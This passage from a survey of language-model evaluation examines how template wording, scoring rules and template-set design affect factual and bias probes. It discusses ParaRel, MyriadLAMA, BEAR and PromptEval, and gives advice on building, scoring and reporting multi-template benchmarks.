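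The result is clearer when the models differ more in size. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues tested LLaMA, a family of left-to-right models from Meta, on a corrected version of ParaRel. They removed facts for which inconsistent answers would be reasonable, such as a games console listed once with Sony as its maker and once with Nintendo. This left 21,830 facts in 30 relations. They also tested Atlas, which looks up 20 passages before it answers.

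| Model | Accuracy, original template | Consistency | All-template accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48% | 60% | 29% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 67% | 67% | 36% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 75% | 71% | 43% |
| Atlas-base, 330 million parameters | 80% | 74% | 42% |
| Atlas-large, 880 million parameters | 81% | 77% | 47% |

Larger LLaMA models did better on all three measures, so the claim that they can supply more facts doesn't depend on one choice of template. But consistency rose by only about 1 point each time the model doubled in size.

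Scale did little to reduce sensitivity to template wording. All-template accuracy is 60% of original-template accuracy for BERT-large and 57% for the largest LLaMA model. The larger model answered many more facts correctly, but it got about the same proportion of them wrong under at least one other template.

Looking up passages helped more. Atlas-base, which does this, was slightly more consistent than a LLaMA model nearly 200 times its size. Without the passages, its consistency fell to 60% and its accuracy to 41%, but it was not designed to work without them.

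Hagström and colleagues gave Atlas-base the same relevant passages for every paraphrase of a fact. Consistency rose from 74% to 79%, so the wording of the template still affected the answer when the evidence was identical.

### Comparisons between languages

Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, used machine translation to extend ParaRel from English to 45 other languages. Native speakers who reviewed samples in 11 of the languages judged 16% of the templates wrong and amended another 20%. Fierro and Søgaard then tested multilingual BERT and XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa. Both models had an average consistency of 43% and were less consistent in most other languages than in English.

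Correcting the template translations barely changed the results, which suggests that poor translation isn't the main explanation. In a couple of languages, the corrections raised consistency and accuracy by 1 or 2 points. Even with a corrected template, though, inserting a name can make the sentence ungrammatical. According to *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025), Multilingual LAMA translated only the templates, whereas later datasets tend to translate whole sentences.

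A full stop at the end of the template had a larger effect than the corrections. The table shows multilingual BERT's results with and without the full stop.

| Language | Accuracy with full stop | Accuracy without | Consistency with full stop | Consistency without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37% | 35% | 54% | 53% |
| Simplified Chinese | 22% | 27% | 46% | 51% |
| Japanese | 13% | 15% | 55% | 52% |

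Removing the full stop from the templates cut the gap in accuracy between English and Chinese from 15 points to 8, so studies could report very different gaps between languages depending on whether their templates include one. Removing it also lowered the ordinary English BERT's accuracy from 39% to 32%.

The Japanese results are another reason to report consistency alongside accuracy. Without the full stop, multilingual BERT was almost as consistent in Japanese as in English. But it answered both templates in a pair correctly 28% of the time in English and 10% in Japanese, partly because it kept giving the same common but wrong word.

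### Claims about social bias

Researchers also often use templates to test models for social bias. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) edited templates from earlier studies by hand. They changed the tense or punctuation, swapped active and passive voice, replaced words with synonyms, or added words that left the main content intact. A small group of language-processing experts reviewed the edits and voted on which to keep.

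The test for masked language models uses the template "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", where the target is a word such as "he" or "she" and the attribute is a positive or negative trait. The score is the percentage of traits that the model associates more strongly with men, after correcting for the model's general preference for male or female words.

| Template | Positive traits | Negative traits |
|---|---|---|
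| [TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE] (original) | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| [TARGET] was [ATTRIBUTE] | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| [TARGET] can be described as [ATTRIBUTE] | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Average of the four edited templates | 52.5% | 55.3% |

The model seems to associate nearly four-fifths of the traits with women when the template uses "is", but more than two-thirds of them with men when it uses "was". The other two edits were "tends to be" and "is prone to being". Judging from the averages, together they scored about 69% for positive traits and 74% for negative ones.

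The figures for positive and negative traits rise and fall together as the template changes. These changes therefore seem to shift the model towards men or women in general, even though the score should correct for such a preference. In the templates with published results, the two figures differ by at most about 4 points, and which one is higher depends on the template. Any claim that the model associates men more with negative traits than with positive ones would have to be based on those differences.

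This test is small, with only four edits to one template. None of them swaps the active and passive forms of a verb, so the test provides no evidence about voice in masked probes. The edits also change the meaning a little. "Is prone to being", for example, usually introduces a fault. But "is" and "was" differ only in tense, and switching between them reversed the result. This is strong evidence against drawing a conclusion about bias from a single template.

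Voice did matter in another of their tests, which used RoBERTa-base fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A doctor bought a coat" implies neither "A woman bought a coat" nor "A man bought a coat", so the correct label for both is "neutral". The researchers compared how often the model chose "neutral" for female and male words. Changing the sentences from active to passive moved the difference from −0.114 to 0.175, which reversed the direction of the apparent bias.

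Results for sentiment analysis were steadier. The researchers tested whether the model rated sentences about one gender as significantly more positive than sentences about the other. Of 40 edited templates, 27 led to the same conclusion as the original. Nine no longer showed a significant difference, three showed one where the original had not, and one reversed the direction of the difference.

### Newer masked language models

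Most of this evidence comes from models that are several years old. No one appears to have compared results template by template for ModernBERT, a more recent masked model, so it is unclear whether particular changes in phrasing, voice or syntax affect it as they affect BERT.

Kissling and colleagues tested ModernBERT with five templates per relation but published only its average accuracy, so their evidence is indirect. ModernBERT-large beat BERT-large by 2.7 points, but ModernBERT-base scored 16.8% against BERT-base's 18.1%. These margins are small enough that different templates might reverse them.

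Their results on confidence suggest that ModernBERT's answers vary with the wording. They compared each model's confidence with its accuracy, first using one template and then averaging over five. The average counts only the templates that produced the chosen answer, so disagreement lowers it. For ModernBERT-large, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 40 points to 12. If the five templates had nearly always produced the same answer, averaging would have changed the confidence much less. The figures don't show how often the answers differed or which wordings caused the differences.

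### Relations that suit a gap

Some relations may suit cloze probes better than others. *The Maskability Index* (Pouramini and Afsharizadeh, 2026) compared templates that have a masked gap with prefix templates, where the model continues the text. It used T5-base, which was trained mainly to fill gaps but can also write text. The relations came from a collection of everyday knowledge about people, objects and events.

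They first calculated how far down the model's list of predictions each correct word was, and averaged this over the words in the answer. For someone who works as a waitress, one correct intention is "to earn money". The model ranked the three words 1st, 53rd and 1st, for an average of 18.3. The index compares this average rank, D, for the two kinds of template:

MI = (D_prefix − D_masked) / D_prefix

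A positive index means that the correct words ranked higher with a gap. The index was 48% for a person's attributes, 38% for an object's location and −66% for a person's intentions. Attributes and locations usually have short answers, while intentions need a phrase.

After a little further training, T5's results broadly agreed with the index. On the six relations with the highest values, T5's answers shared more words with the reference answers under masked templates than under prefix templates. On the other three, the two formats did about equally well. The index can therefore help identify relations that suit masked templates, but its strongly negative value for intentions corresponded to only a small advantage for the prefix template.

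The study covers nine relations and doesn't compare paraphrases, so it can't show which wording of a masked template works best. But it gives another reason not to extend LAMA's results to longer answers, since the short answers LAMA allows are the kind that did well with a gap in this study.

### Models that write from left to right

Generative models have largely replaced masked ones, and larger generative models seem to be less sensitive to wording. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions, using five templates that differed in details such as capital letters and separators. They estimated how much each combination of words in the question pushed the model towards the correct answer, then measured how much these effects changed between templates.

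The effects changed less in larger models and in models further trained on instructions. Adding even one worked example to the prompt also made the effects more stable. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their parts, were more sensitive than ordinary ones. A second experiment with paraphrased and reordered instructions found the same patterns.

Even when a model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important effects changed substantially. A stable answer therefore doesn't mean the model processed the two prompts in the same way. A large internal change may also make no difference to the user.

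The same caution applies to Liu and Chu's comparison of types of edit in models with up to 4 billion parameters. Changing the order of words moved the models' internal vectors further than replacing a word with a synonym, and typing errors moved them further than paraphrases did. This suggests which edits are riskiest, but Liu and Chu measured changes in the vectors rather than wrong answers.

### How much of the effect comes from strict scoring

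Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the way researchers score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring explains much of the apparent sensitivity in recent generative models. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. For multiple-choice questions, the usual method compares the probabilities of the answer options. The alternative was to let the model write an answer and have another language model judge whether it had the same meaning as the correct one.

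On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under the usual method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The study also reports a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which is inconsistent with that figure, because 12 scores with such a small standard deviation can't be more than about 2.4 points apart.) The judge also made the ranking of four open models much more stable, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

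The usual method never lets the model write an answer, so part of the improvement may come from testing it in a more natural way rather than from changing how strictly answers are scored. The mathematics benchmark is a cleaner case because a program already recognised different ways of writing the same answer. Its rankings were equally stable with the program and the judge, at 0.96.

Strict scoring doesn't explain all of the sensitivity, even in this study. Human annotators checked the model's answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. This share ranged from 12% on a set of short factual questions to 48% on a set of graduate-level science questions.

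Scoring has also clearly distorted the results of cloze probes, as with LAMA's religion template and the hypernyms that Hanna and Mareček checked by hand. The size of the candidate list matters too. When Shaier and colleagues increased the list for the SQuAD probes from 303 answers to 8,827 and left the sentences unchanged, BERT-large's score fell from 44% to 27% and RoBERTa-large's from 14% to zero.

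Consistency is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares a model's answers with each other, so a missing gold answer can't lower it. It can still count two compatible answers as a disagreement. Hagström and colleagues found overlapping candidates in 12 of their 30 relations, such as Glasgow and Scotland for birthplaces. They also found that awkward sentences, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", affected the consistency of every model they tested, and in those cases the model's answer does change, even though the template is at fault.

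Better scoring can remove false differences between templates, especially when a relation has several true answers or allows more than one type of answer, but it can't make a model assign the same probabilities to two different sentences. The bias test for masked models is the strongest example. It uses only the probabilities of male and female words, with no gold answers or list of accepted phrasings, yet changing "is" to "was" reversed the result.

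## How to build and score a diverse template set

Averaging over several templates makes a result depend less on any one wording, but only if the templates differ in ways that affect the model. Ten variations on "[X] was developed by [MASK]" all use the passive, put the gap at the end and can be completed with a date as well as a company. If that pattern makes BERT favour Microsoft, it will probably do so in all ten. The ten scores will be close together, and their average will look more reliable than it is.

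A standard formula shows how little near-copies add. Suppose that scores vary from one wording to another with variance σ², and that the scores of any two templates in the set have a correlation of ρ. The average over n templates then has this variance:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For ten unrelated templates, ρ is 0 and the variance falls to a tenth of σ². If ρ is 0.8, the variance of ten templates falls only to 0.82σ², which is hardly better than a single template. Adding more templates that are this similar never brings the variance below 0.8σ².

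For *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba built MyriadLAMA, which has 100 templates for each relation, in five groups of 20. Each group contains one hand-written template and 19 rewordings of it by GPT-4. BERT-large gave matching answers to 28.8% of the template pairs within a group but only 11.3% of the pairs from different groups, so a new hand-written template added more variety than another rewording of an old one.

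### A coverage table

To avoid near-copies, a tester can list the features that might matter and try to write a template for each combination. The table shows the result for the relation between a product and its developer.

| | Gap last | Gap first |
|---|---|---|
| "Develop", passive | [X] was developed by [MASK]. | [MASK] is the company that [X] was developed by. (clumsy) |
| "Develop", active | The company that developed [X] is [MASK]. | [MASK] developed [X]. |
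| "Create" | [X] was created by [MASK]. | [MASK] created [X]. |
| Noun instead of a verb | The developer of [X] is [MASK]. | [MASK] is the developer of [X]. |
| "Release" | Changes the meaning: [X] was released by [MASK]. | Changes the meaning: [MASK] released [X]. |
| Added clause | [X] is a product and was developed by [MASK]. | [MASK] developed [X], which is a product. |
| Appositive | The product [X] was developed by [MASK]. | [MASK] developed the product [X]. |
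| Plural | Changes the meaning: The developers of [X] are [MASK]. | Changes the meaning: [MASK] are the developers of [X]. |
| Quantifier | Ungrammatical: All [X] were developed by [MASK]. | Changes the meaning: [MASK] developed most of [X]. |

Twelve of the 18 cells are usable. "Release" fails because one company often releases a video game that another developed. The plural suggests several developers, and "all" doesn't work before the name of a single product. The last two rows would be more useful for a relation between categories, since the same category can fill "A robin is a [MASK]", "Robins are [MASK]" and "All robins are [MASK]".

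The table's purpose is to spread the templates widely. Testing the effect of one feature still needs matched pairs.

Two templates in the same cell can also give very different results. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on instructions such as "Write a word that excludes the letter" followed by a letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's average accuracy by 28 points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. Two or three templates per cell are therefore safer than one, as long as every cell has about the same number.

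### MyriadLAMA: a hundred templates per relation

MyriadLAMA starts from the version of LAMA without easily guessed names, which has 41 relations. Zhao wrote five templates for each relation, and GPT-4 reworded each template 19 times. Human reviewers then removed poor templates, leaving 4,100. For every relation, one of Zhao's five templates is a question followed by its answer, such as "Who developed [X]? [Y]." Others imply the relation without naming it, such as "[X] spent the last years of life in [Y]" for a place of death.

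The researchers also added alternative names for subjects and objects, so that both "UK" and "Britain" count as correct. They then added further true answers from the source data. If LAMA listed only the guitar as John Lennon's instrument, for example, they could add the piano. The resulting set has 34,048 facts and 6,492,800 prompts, about 263 for each combination of subject and relation.

Zhao scored the quality of 200 templates each from MyriadLAMA, ParaRel and the collection by Jiang and colleagues, without knowing their source. A template earned one point each for being fluent, fitting every fact in the relation, being true only of such facts, and fitting at least some of them. MyriadLAMA averaged 3.59 out of 4, close to ParaRel's 3.67 and far above the 1.54 for Jiang and colleagues' templates. MyriadLAMA's templates also varied more in wording and syntax than those in either of the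 other sets.

This check is weaker because its only judge had also written many of the templates. Some of the published examples clearly change the question. GPT-4 reworded "Which entity does [X] belong to?", which asks what something is part of, as "Who owns [X]?" It also turned a template about where someone's career began into "[X] began earning their stripes in the field of [Y]", which asks for a profession.

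### BELIEF: four measures from the same prompts

BELIEF is the scoring method that goes with MyriadLAMA. It reports four things:

1. For accuracy, the program picks one prompt at random for each fact and calculates the share of correct answers. It repeats this 50,000 times and takes the mean.
2. Fluctuation is the range and the standard deviation of those 50,000 accuracies.
3. Consistency is the share of prompt pairs with matching answers, as in ParaRel.
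4. For overconfidence, the program sorts the prompts by the probability of the model's top answer and divides them into ten equal groups. It subtracts each group's accuracy from its average probability, then averages the ten differences.

In the second step, a tester who wants to measure the effect of wording should use one template for all the facts in a relation. If the program chose a template independently for each of the 24,643 subject-relation combinations, good and bad choices would cancel out, and the standard deviation could be at most 0.5/√24,643, or 0.3 points. The reported standard deviation for BERT-large is 2.2 points, so each draw probably used one template per relation.

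The overconfidence score can also hide errors. Because the groups are equal in size and the differences keep their signs, the score equals the average probability minus the overall accuracy. A model that is far too confident in some groups and not confident enough in others can still score zero.

| Model | Mean accuracy | Range | Consistency | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 11.0% | 15.3 points | 16.8% | 21.5 points |
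| BERT-large | 11.0% | 15.7 points | 17.1% | 20.5 points |
| BERT-large, whole-word version | 13.6% | 15.2 points | 15.2% | 10.0 points |
| Llama-3-8B, with four examples in the same template | 72.7% | 2.2 points | 40.2% | −5.8 points |

The whole-word version of BERT-large learned by predicting all the fragments of a hidden word at once. With LAMA's single templates, it tied with ordinary BERT-large at 24.5% accuracy. With MyriadLAMA's templates, it was 2.6 points more accurate and much less overconfident, though slightly less consistent. Testing with LAMA's templates alone would have missed all three differences.

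Llama's consistency looks too low for its accuracy. With an average accuracy of 72.7%, both answers must be correct in at least 0.727² = 53% of the prompt pairs, yet only 40.2% of the pairs count as matching. So at least 13% of the pairs must contain two correct answers that the program counted as different, such as "UK" and "Britain". Grouping equivalent names before comparing answers would remove some of these false mismatches.

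Averaging can also dilute a template's bias. When the researchers replaced the subject with meaningless text, one template for "instance of" ("[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements") gave "science" a probability of 52.8%. Its average probability over all the relation's templates was 8.3%.

### BEAR: scoring whole sentences

BEAR has far fewer templates than MyriadLAMA but much more carefully chosen facts. Wiland and colleagues started with the 234 relations in KAMEL, and two of the researchers independently judged which to keep. The team removed relations whose facts change quickly, such as a person's place of residence, and those for which Wikidata lists only some of the true answers. They also left out subjects whose names give the answer away, such as "Apple Watch" when the answer is "Apple".

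The large version has 78 relations and 40,916 facts. The standard version has 60 relations and 7,731 facts, mostly about subjects with popular Wikipedia pages. Within each relation, every answer is correct for the same number of facts.

Each relation has three templates. The researchers took the first from LAMA where they could, asked GPT-4 for more, and chose the best by hand. They then filled each template with five random pairs of names and asked GPT-4 to check the resulting sentences for mistakes.

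BEAR uses the whole-sentence scoring that Kissling and colleagues later applied to ModernBERT, on the same facts. For the capital of Uganda, one example gives these log-likelihoods:

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| The capital of Uganda is Kampala. | −6.2 |
| The capital of Uganda is Bandar Seri Begawan. | −7.1 |
| The capital of Uganda is Thimphu. | −8.4 |
| The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires. | −9.8 |

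When the program masks a fragment of a longer word, it also masks the fragments that follow it in that word. Otherwise "##uven" and "##ir" would make "so", the first fragment of "souvenir", easy to predict, and scores for long words would be too high.

Wiland and colleagues found that scoring only the answer's tokens lowered accuracy, so the probabilities of the other words in the sentence also help identify the right answer. Dividing the total by the number of tokens also lowered accuracy, probably because it favours long answers, whose later tokens are easy to predict.

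BERT-base scored 18.4%, BERT-large 19.9%, RoBERTa-large 21.5% and Llama-2-13B 66.9%. Random guessing would score 4.7%. The standard error over the three templates was 1.3 points or less for every model.

Despite these small errors, wording can matter a lot for individual relations in BEAR, such as "capital of". BERT-base scored 63% with "[X] is the capital of [Y]", 65% with "[X] serves as the capital of [Y]" and 20% with "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]". Too few countries have their government outside the capital to explain the gap. Results for each relation are essential because this one has at most 60 of the 7,731 facts, so even a 43-point drop changes the overall score by only about 0.3 points.

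Two other checks support the dataset. Of 100 facts sampled from the large version, other sources confirmed 96, and only about 11% had more than one correct answer on the list, compared with 35% in T-REx. BioGPT, which has the same design as GPT-2 but was trained only on biomedical abstracts, scored 10.8%, while GPT-2-medium, trained on general web text, scored 19.0%, as expected if the probe measures general knowledge.

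Whole-sentence scoring doesn't fix a badly written template. One of BEAR's sentences is "Gary Trent Jr. was educated at the Duke University", where "the" is wrong. Llama-2-13B scored "the University of Washington" higher, which is false but grammatical. The template's fixed "the" may have favored the wrong answer, and GPT-4's check of five examples didn't prevent this.

BEAR also has only three short statements per relation, so it fills little of the coverage table. Because it supplies the candidate answers, it can't show whether a template alone leads the model to the right type of answer.

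### One set of answers, several scores

Suppose that a tester tries ten facts with four templates, A to D, and gets these invented results:

| Facts | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 facts | right | right | right | right |
| 4 facts | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 3 facts | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The model gives 20 correct answers out of 40, so its mean accuracy is 50%. It gets seven of the ten facts right under at least one template, so its any-template accuracy is 70%. It gets three right under every template, so its all-template accuracy is 30%.

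A tester would report 70% using only A or B, but 30% using only C or D. If another near-copy of A replaced C, the mean would rise to (3 × 70 + 30) / 4 = 60%, although the model is the same. Any-template and all-template accuracy would stay at 70% and 30%.

A tester who knows which templates are near-copies can fix this problem by averaging within each kind first. That gives 70% for the strong kind and 30% for the weak one, and the average of the two is 50% again. Each cell of the coverage table can serve as one kind.

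Each template could instead get two of the middle four facts right. Every template would then score 50%, and the mean, any-template and all-template figures would stay the same. A tester who compared only the templates' total scores would conclude that wording makes no difference, although it changes the result for four of the ten facts.

### How much of the variation comes from wording

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, express this dependence as a single number. For each problem, they find θ, the share of its paraphrases that the model gets right. The variance within that problem is θ(1 − θ). The mean of these variances is the variance attributable to paraphrasing, or VAP. Dividing it by the total variance gives the share that comes from wording:

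PVAP = mean of θ(1 − θ) / [A(1 − A)]

A is the accuracy over all the answers. In the example, θ is 1 for three facts, 0.5 for four and 0 for three. Only the four facts with θ = 0.5 have any variance, 0.25 each, so the VAP is 4 × 0.25 / 10 = 0.10. The total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and wording accounts for 0.10 / 0.25 = 40% of it. The remaining 60% comes from differences between facts.

If a second near-copy of A replaced C, θ would be 0.75 for the middle facts. The VAP would fall to 0.075, the total variance to 0.24, and the VAP's share of that total to 31%. Near-copies therefore distort a model's measured accuracy and make the model look less sensitive to wording.

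Srikanth and colleagues also report the probability that two paraphrases of a problem are both right or both wrong:

P_C = 1 − 2 × VAP

For the original example, this is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. The formula allows the same template to be drawn twice, which inflates the result when there are only a few templates. Among pairs of different templates, the probability is 73%. Multiplying the VAP by n/(n − 1), here 4/3, corrects for this and raises the share of variance from 40% to about 53%. The 40% figure describes these four templates, but if they are a fair sample of a wider range of wordings, 53% is a better estimate for that range. The correction also matters when relations have different numbers of templates.

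Unlike ParaRel's consistency measure, P_C counts two different wrong answers as agreement. It also tends to be high when a model is almost always wrong. At 10% accuracy, P_C can't fall below 82%, so it needs to be reported alongside accuracy.

The study applied these measures to 1,000 reasoning problems with 7,782 human-written paraphrases. In one of its four datasets, the task was to judge whether a new sentence made a conclusion more or less likely. RoBERTa-large was right 84.6% of the time, with a P_C of 90.1%. By the formulas above, wording accounts for about 38% of the variance in its correctness. The method needs only right-or-wrong scores, so it also suits cloze probes.

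Srikanth and colleagues also compared the human paraphrases with ones written by language models. The machine-written paraphrases changed fewer words and less of the syntax. RoBERTa appeared more consistent on them in three of the four datasets. A template set written entirely by language models is therefore likely to understate the effect of wording.

### Which score to use

The right score depends on what the tester wants to know.

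| Question | Score | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the model do with a typical wording? | Mean accuracy | 50% |
| How well could it do with one well-chosen template? | Best template, tested on new facts | 70% |
| How many facts can some wording in the set bring out? | Any-template accuracy | 70% |
| How many facts does it get right whatever the wording? | All-template accuracy | 30% |

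Mizrahi and colleagues make a similar argument about instruction-following language models. They recommend average performance across templates for people presenting a new model, and best-template performance for people building one fixed prompt into a product. The two can differ greatly. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B both reached 74% with their best templates but averaged only 17% and 15%. Anyone who picks the best template should test it on new examples, because part of its higher score may be luck.

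They also propose a combined score, which lowers the best result according to how far the average falls below it:

Combined = best × [1 − (best − mean)]

The combined score in the example is 0.70 × (1 − 0.20) = 56%. This score is useful for ranking models that need to be both accurate and robust, but it isn't a proportion of anything, so it is harder to interpret than the two figures it is calculated from. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a set of tests for Italian, uses the best, average and combined scores. It also includes the lowest score that any model gets with each prompt, which helps to identify prompts that work badly for particular models.

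Any-template and all-template accuracy both depend on the number of templates, which ranges from 2 to 20 per relation in ParaRel. To compare relations fairly, a tester can repeatedly sample the same number of templates from each relation and average the results.

### Objections to using many templates

Unnatural templates lower the mean score. BERT-large averaged 11.0% on MyriadLAMA, compared with 24.5% with LAMA's templates, and scored less than 0.1% with the worst template for each relation. Some of those templates are sentences that hardly anyone would write.

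People should judge whether the template sentences are natural before testing any model on them. Removing the templates with the lowest scores instead would keep the ones that happen to suggest common answers. The tester can report the median as well as the mean, because a few very bad templates affect the median less.

Poor templates may do less harm when the aim is to rank models. Mizrahi and colleagues had people check about 5,000 machine-written instructions, and roughly 10% in one benchmark and 16% in another were faulty. Removing the faulty ones barely changed the ranking of the models. The correlation between the rankings before and after averaged at least 0.95, where 1 means an identical order, excluding one task that seemed to have a scoring error. The accuracies themselves may still have changed, and none of the tests were cloze probes.

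Templates can differ slightly in meaning as long as they have the same correct answer for every fact in the test. If they do, the differences in meaning don't justify a changed answer. Srikanth and colleagues accepted paraphrases on this basis. In a scene at a grocery checkout, for example, "The man saved 10% with a coupon" could replace "The man got a discount", because both make it more likely that he is smiling. When four people judged 100 paraphrases by this rule, they agreed closely (a kappa of 0.81).

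A tester can check cloze templates by reading them as complete sentences with real names filled in. For example, "[X] spent the last years of life in [Y]" works for most people's place of death but not for someone who died on a journey. The tester can remove such facts or drop the template, then recalculate the scores to see whether the doubtful cases affected the conclusion.

Any-template accuracy counts lucky guesses as knowledge, and this inflation grows quickly with the number of templates. A model guessing at random among 25 candidates would be right 4% of the time with one template. If its guesses were independent, it would be right at least once for 1 − 0.96⁴ = 15% of the facts with four templates, and for 98% with a hundred. Guesses from real templates aren't independent, so the true inflation is smaller, but it is hard to know by how much.

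The tester can estimate how much of any-template accuracy comes from common answers and luck by shuffling the gold answers among a relation's subjects and rescoring the same predictions. If accuracy is 66% with the real answers and 40% with the shuffled ones, common answers and luck could account for much of the 66%. Template-only predictions show which answers each template favours. The tester can also require a correct answer under at least two templates of different kinds.

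### The cost of more templates

Testing many templates on BERT takes little computing time. Running all 6.5 million MyriadLAMA prompts through BERT-large took 7.4 hours on one GPU. At that speed, running the 12 usable templates in the coverage table on as many facts as T-REx contains would take about half an hour. Whole-sentence scoring is slower because it needs a separate calculation for each token of each candidate sentence, but scoring the standard version of BEAR with BERT-base still took only about 16 minutes.

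Large template sets take a long time to run on larger models. Llama-3-8B took 82 hours on MyriadLAMA when each prompt included examples. Mizrahi and colleagues saved money on OpenAI's models by drawing a random template for each test item, then repeating the process 20 times. This gives a good estimate of the mean score across templates, but the spread between runs is a poor measure of the differences between templates, because each run mixes them.

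Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimate the whole range of template scores from a small sample. Their method, PromptEval, works in three steps:

1. The program chooses which combinations of template and question to test, so that every template and every question gets about the same number of tests.
2. It uses the results to estimate how easy each template is (aᵢ) and how hard each question is (bⱼ). The estimated probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−(aᵢ − bⱼ))).
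3. It fills in the untested combinations with these probabilities and calculates a score for every template.

On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, this method accurately estimated the spread of scores over 100 templates with the compute needed to run two templates in full. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reporting the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as what an inexperienced user might get.

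The formula assumes that, apart from differences in question difficulty, a template helps or hurts every question equally, which is doubtful for cloze probes. In MyriadLAMA, BERT-large scored 44.5% with the best template for each relation but 65.6% when a fact counted as correct if any template got it right, so different facts often needed different templates (though luck explains part of the gap). PromptEval could still estimate the spread of template scores, but any-template and all-template accuracy require running every template on every fact in the sample. To save money on those two measures, it is better to test fewer facts.

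### What to report

A result from a template set is hard to interpret without the details of how the tester built and scored it. A full report should state:

- the exact text of every template, including punctuation, and its place in the coverage table
- who wrote and checked the templates, how many they rejected and why, and whether they did so before seeing any model's answers
- how the program chose the model's answer, with the candidate set if there was one, and which alternative names and answers it accepted
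- the accuracy of each template on each relation, along with the mean and the range
- any-template and all-template accuracy, with the number of templates behind them
- consistency, and the share of variance that comes from wording
- the results of controls, such as always giving the most common answer, leaving out the subject and shuffling the gold answers
- which facts the tester used to choose a template, if the report gives a best-template score

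The scoring rule deserves as much detail as the templates, because Hua and colleagues found that changing the rule can make model rankings much more stable.

Margins of error also need care, because testing 1,000 facts with 12 templates doesn't amount to 12,000 independent tests. To see how much the score depends on the choice of facts, a tester can repeatedly draw facts at random with replacement, keeping all 12 answers to each fact together, and recalculate the score each time. Doing the same with kinds of template shows how much the score depends on the wording.

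The most useful addition is a file with the model's answer for every fact under every template. Other researchers could then remove a template they consider faulty, count a missing synonym as correct, or calculate a different score without running the model again.
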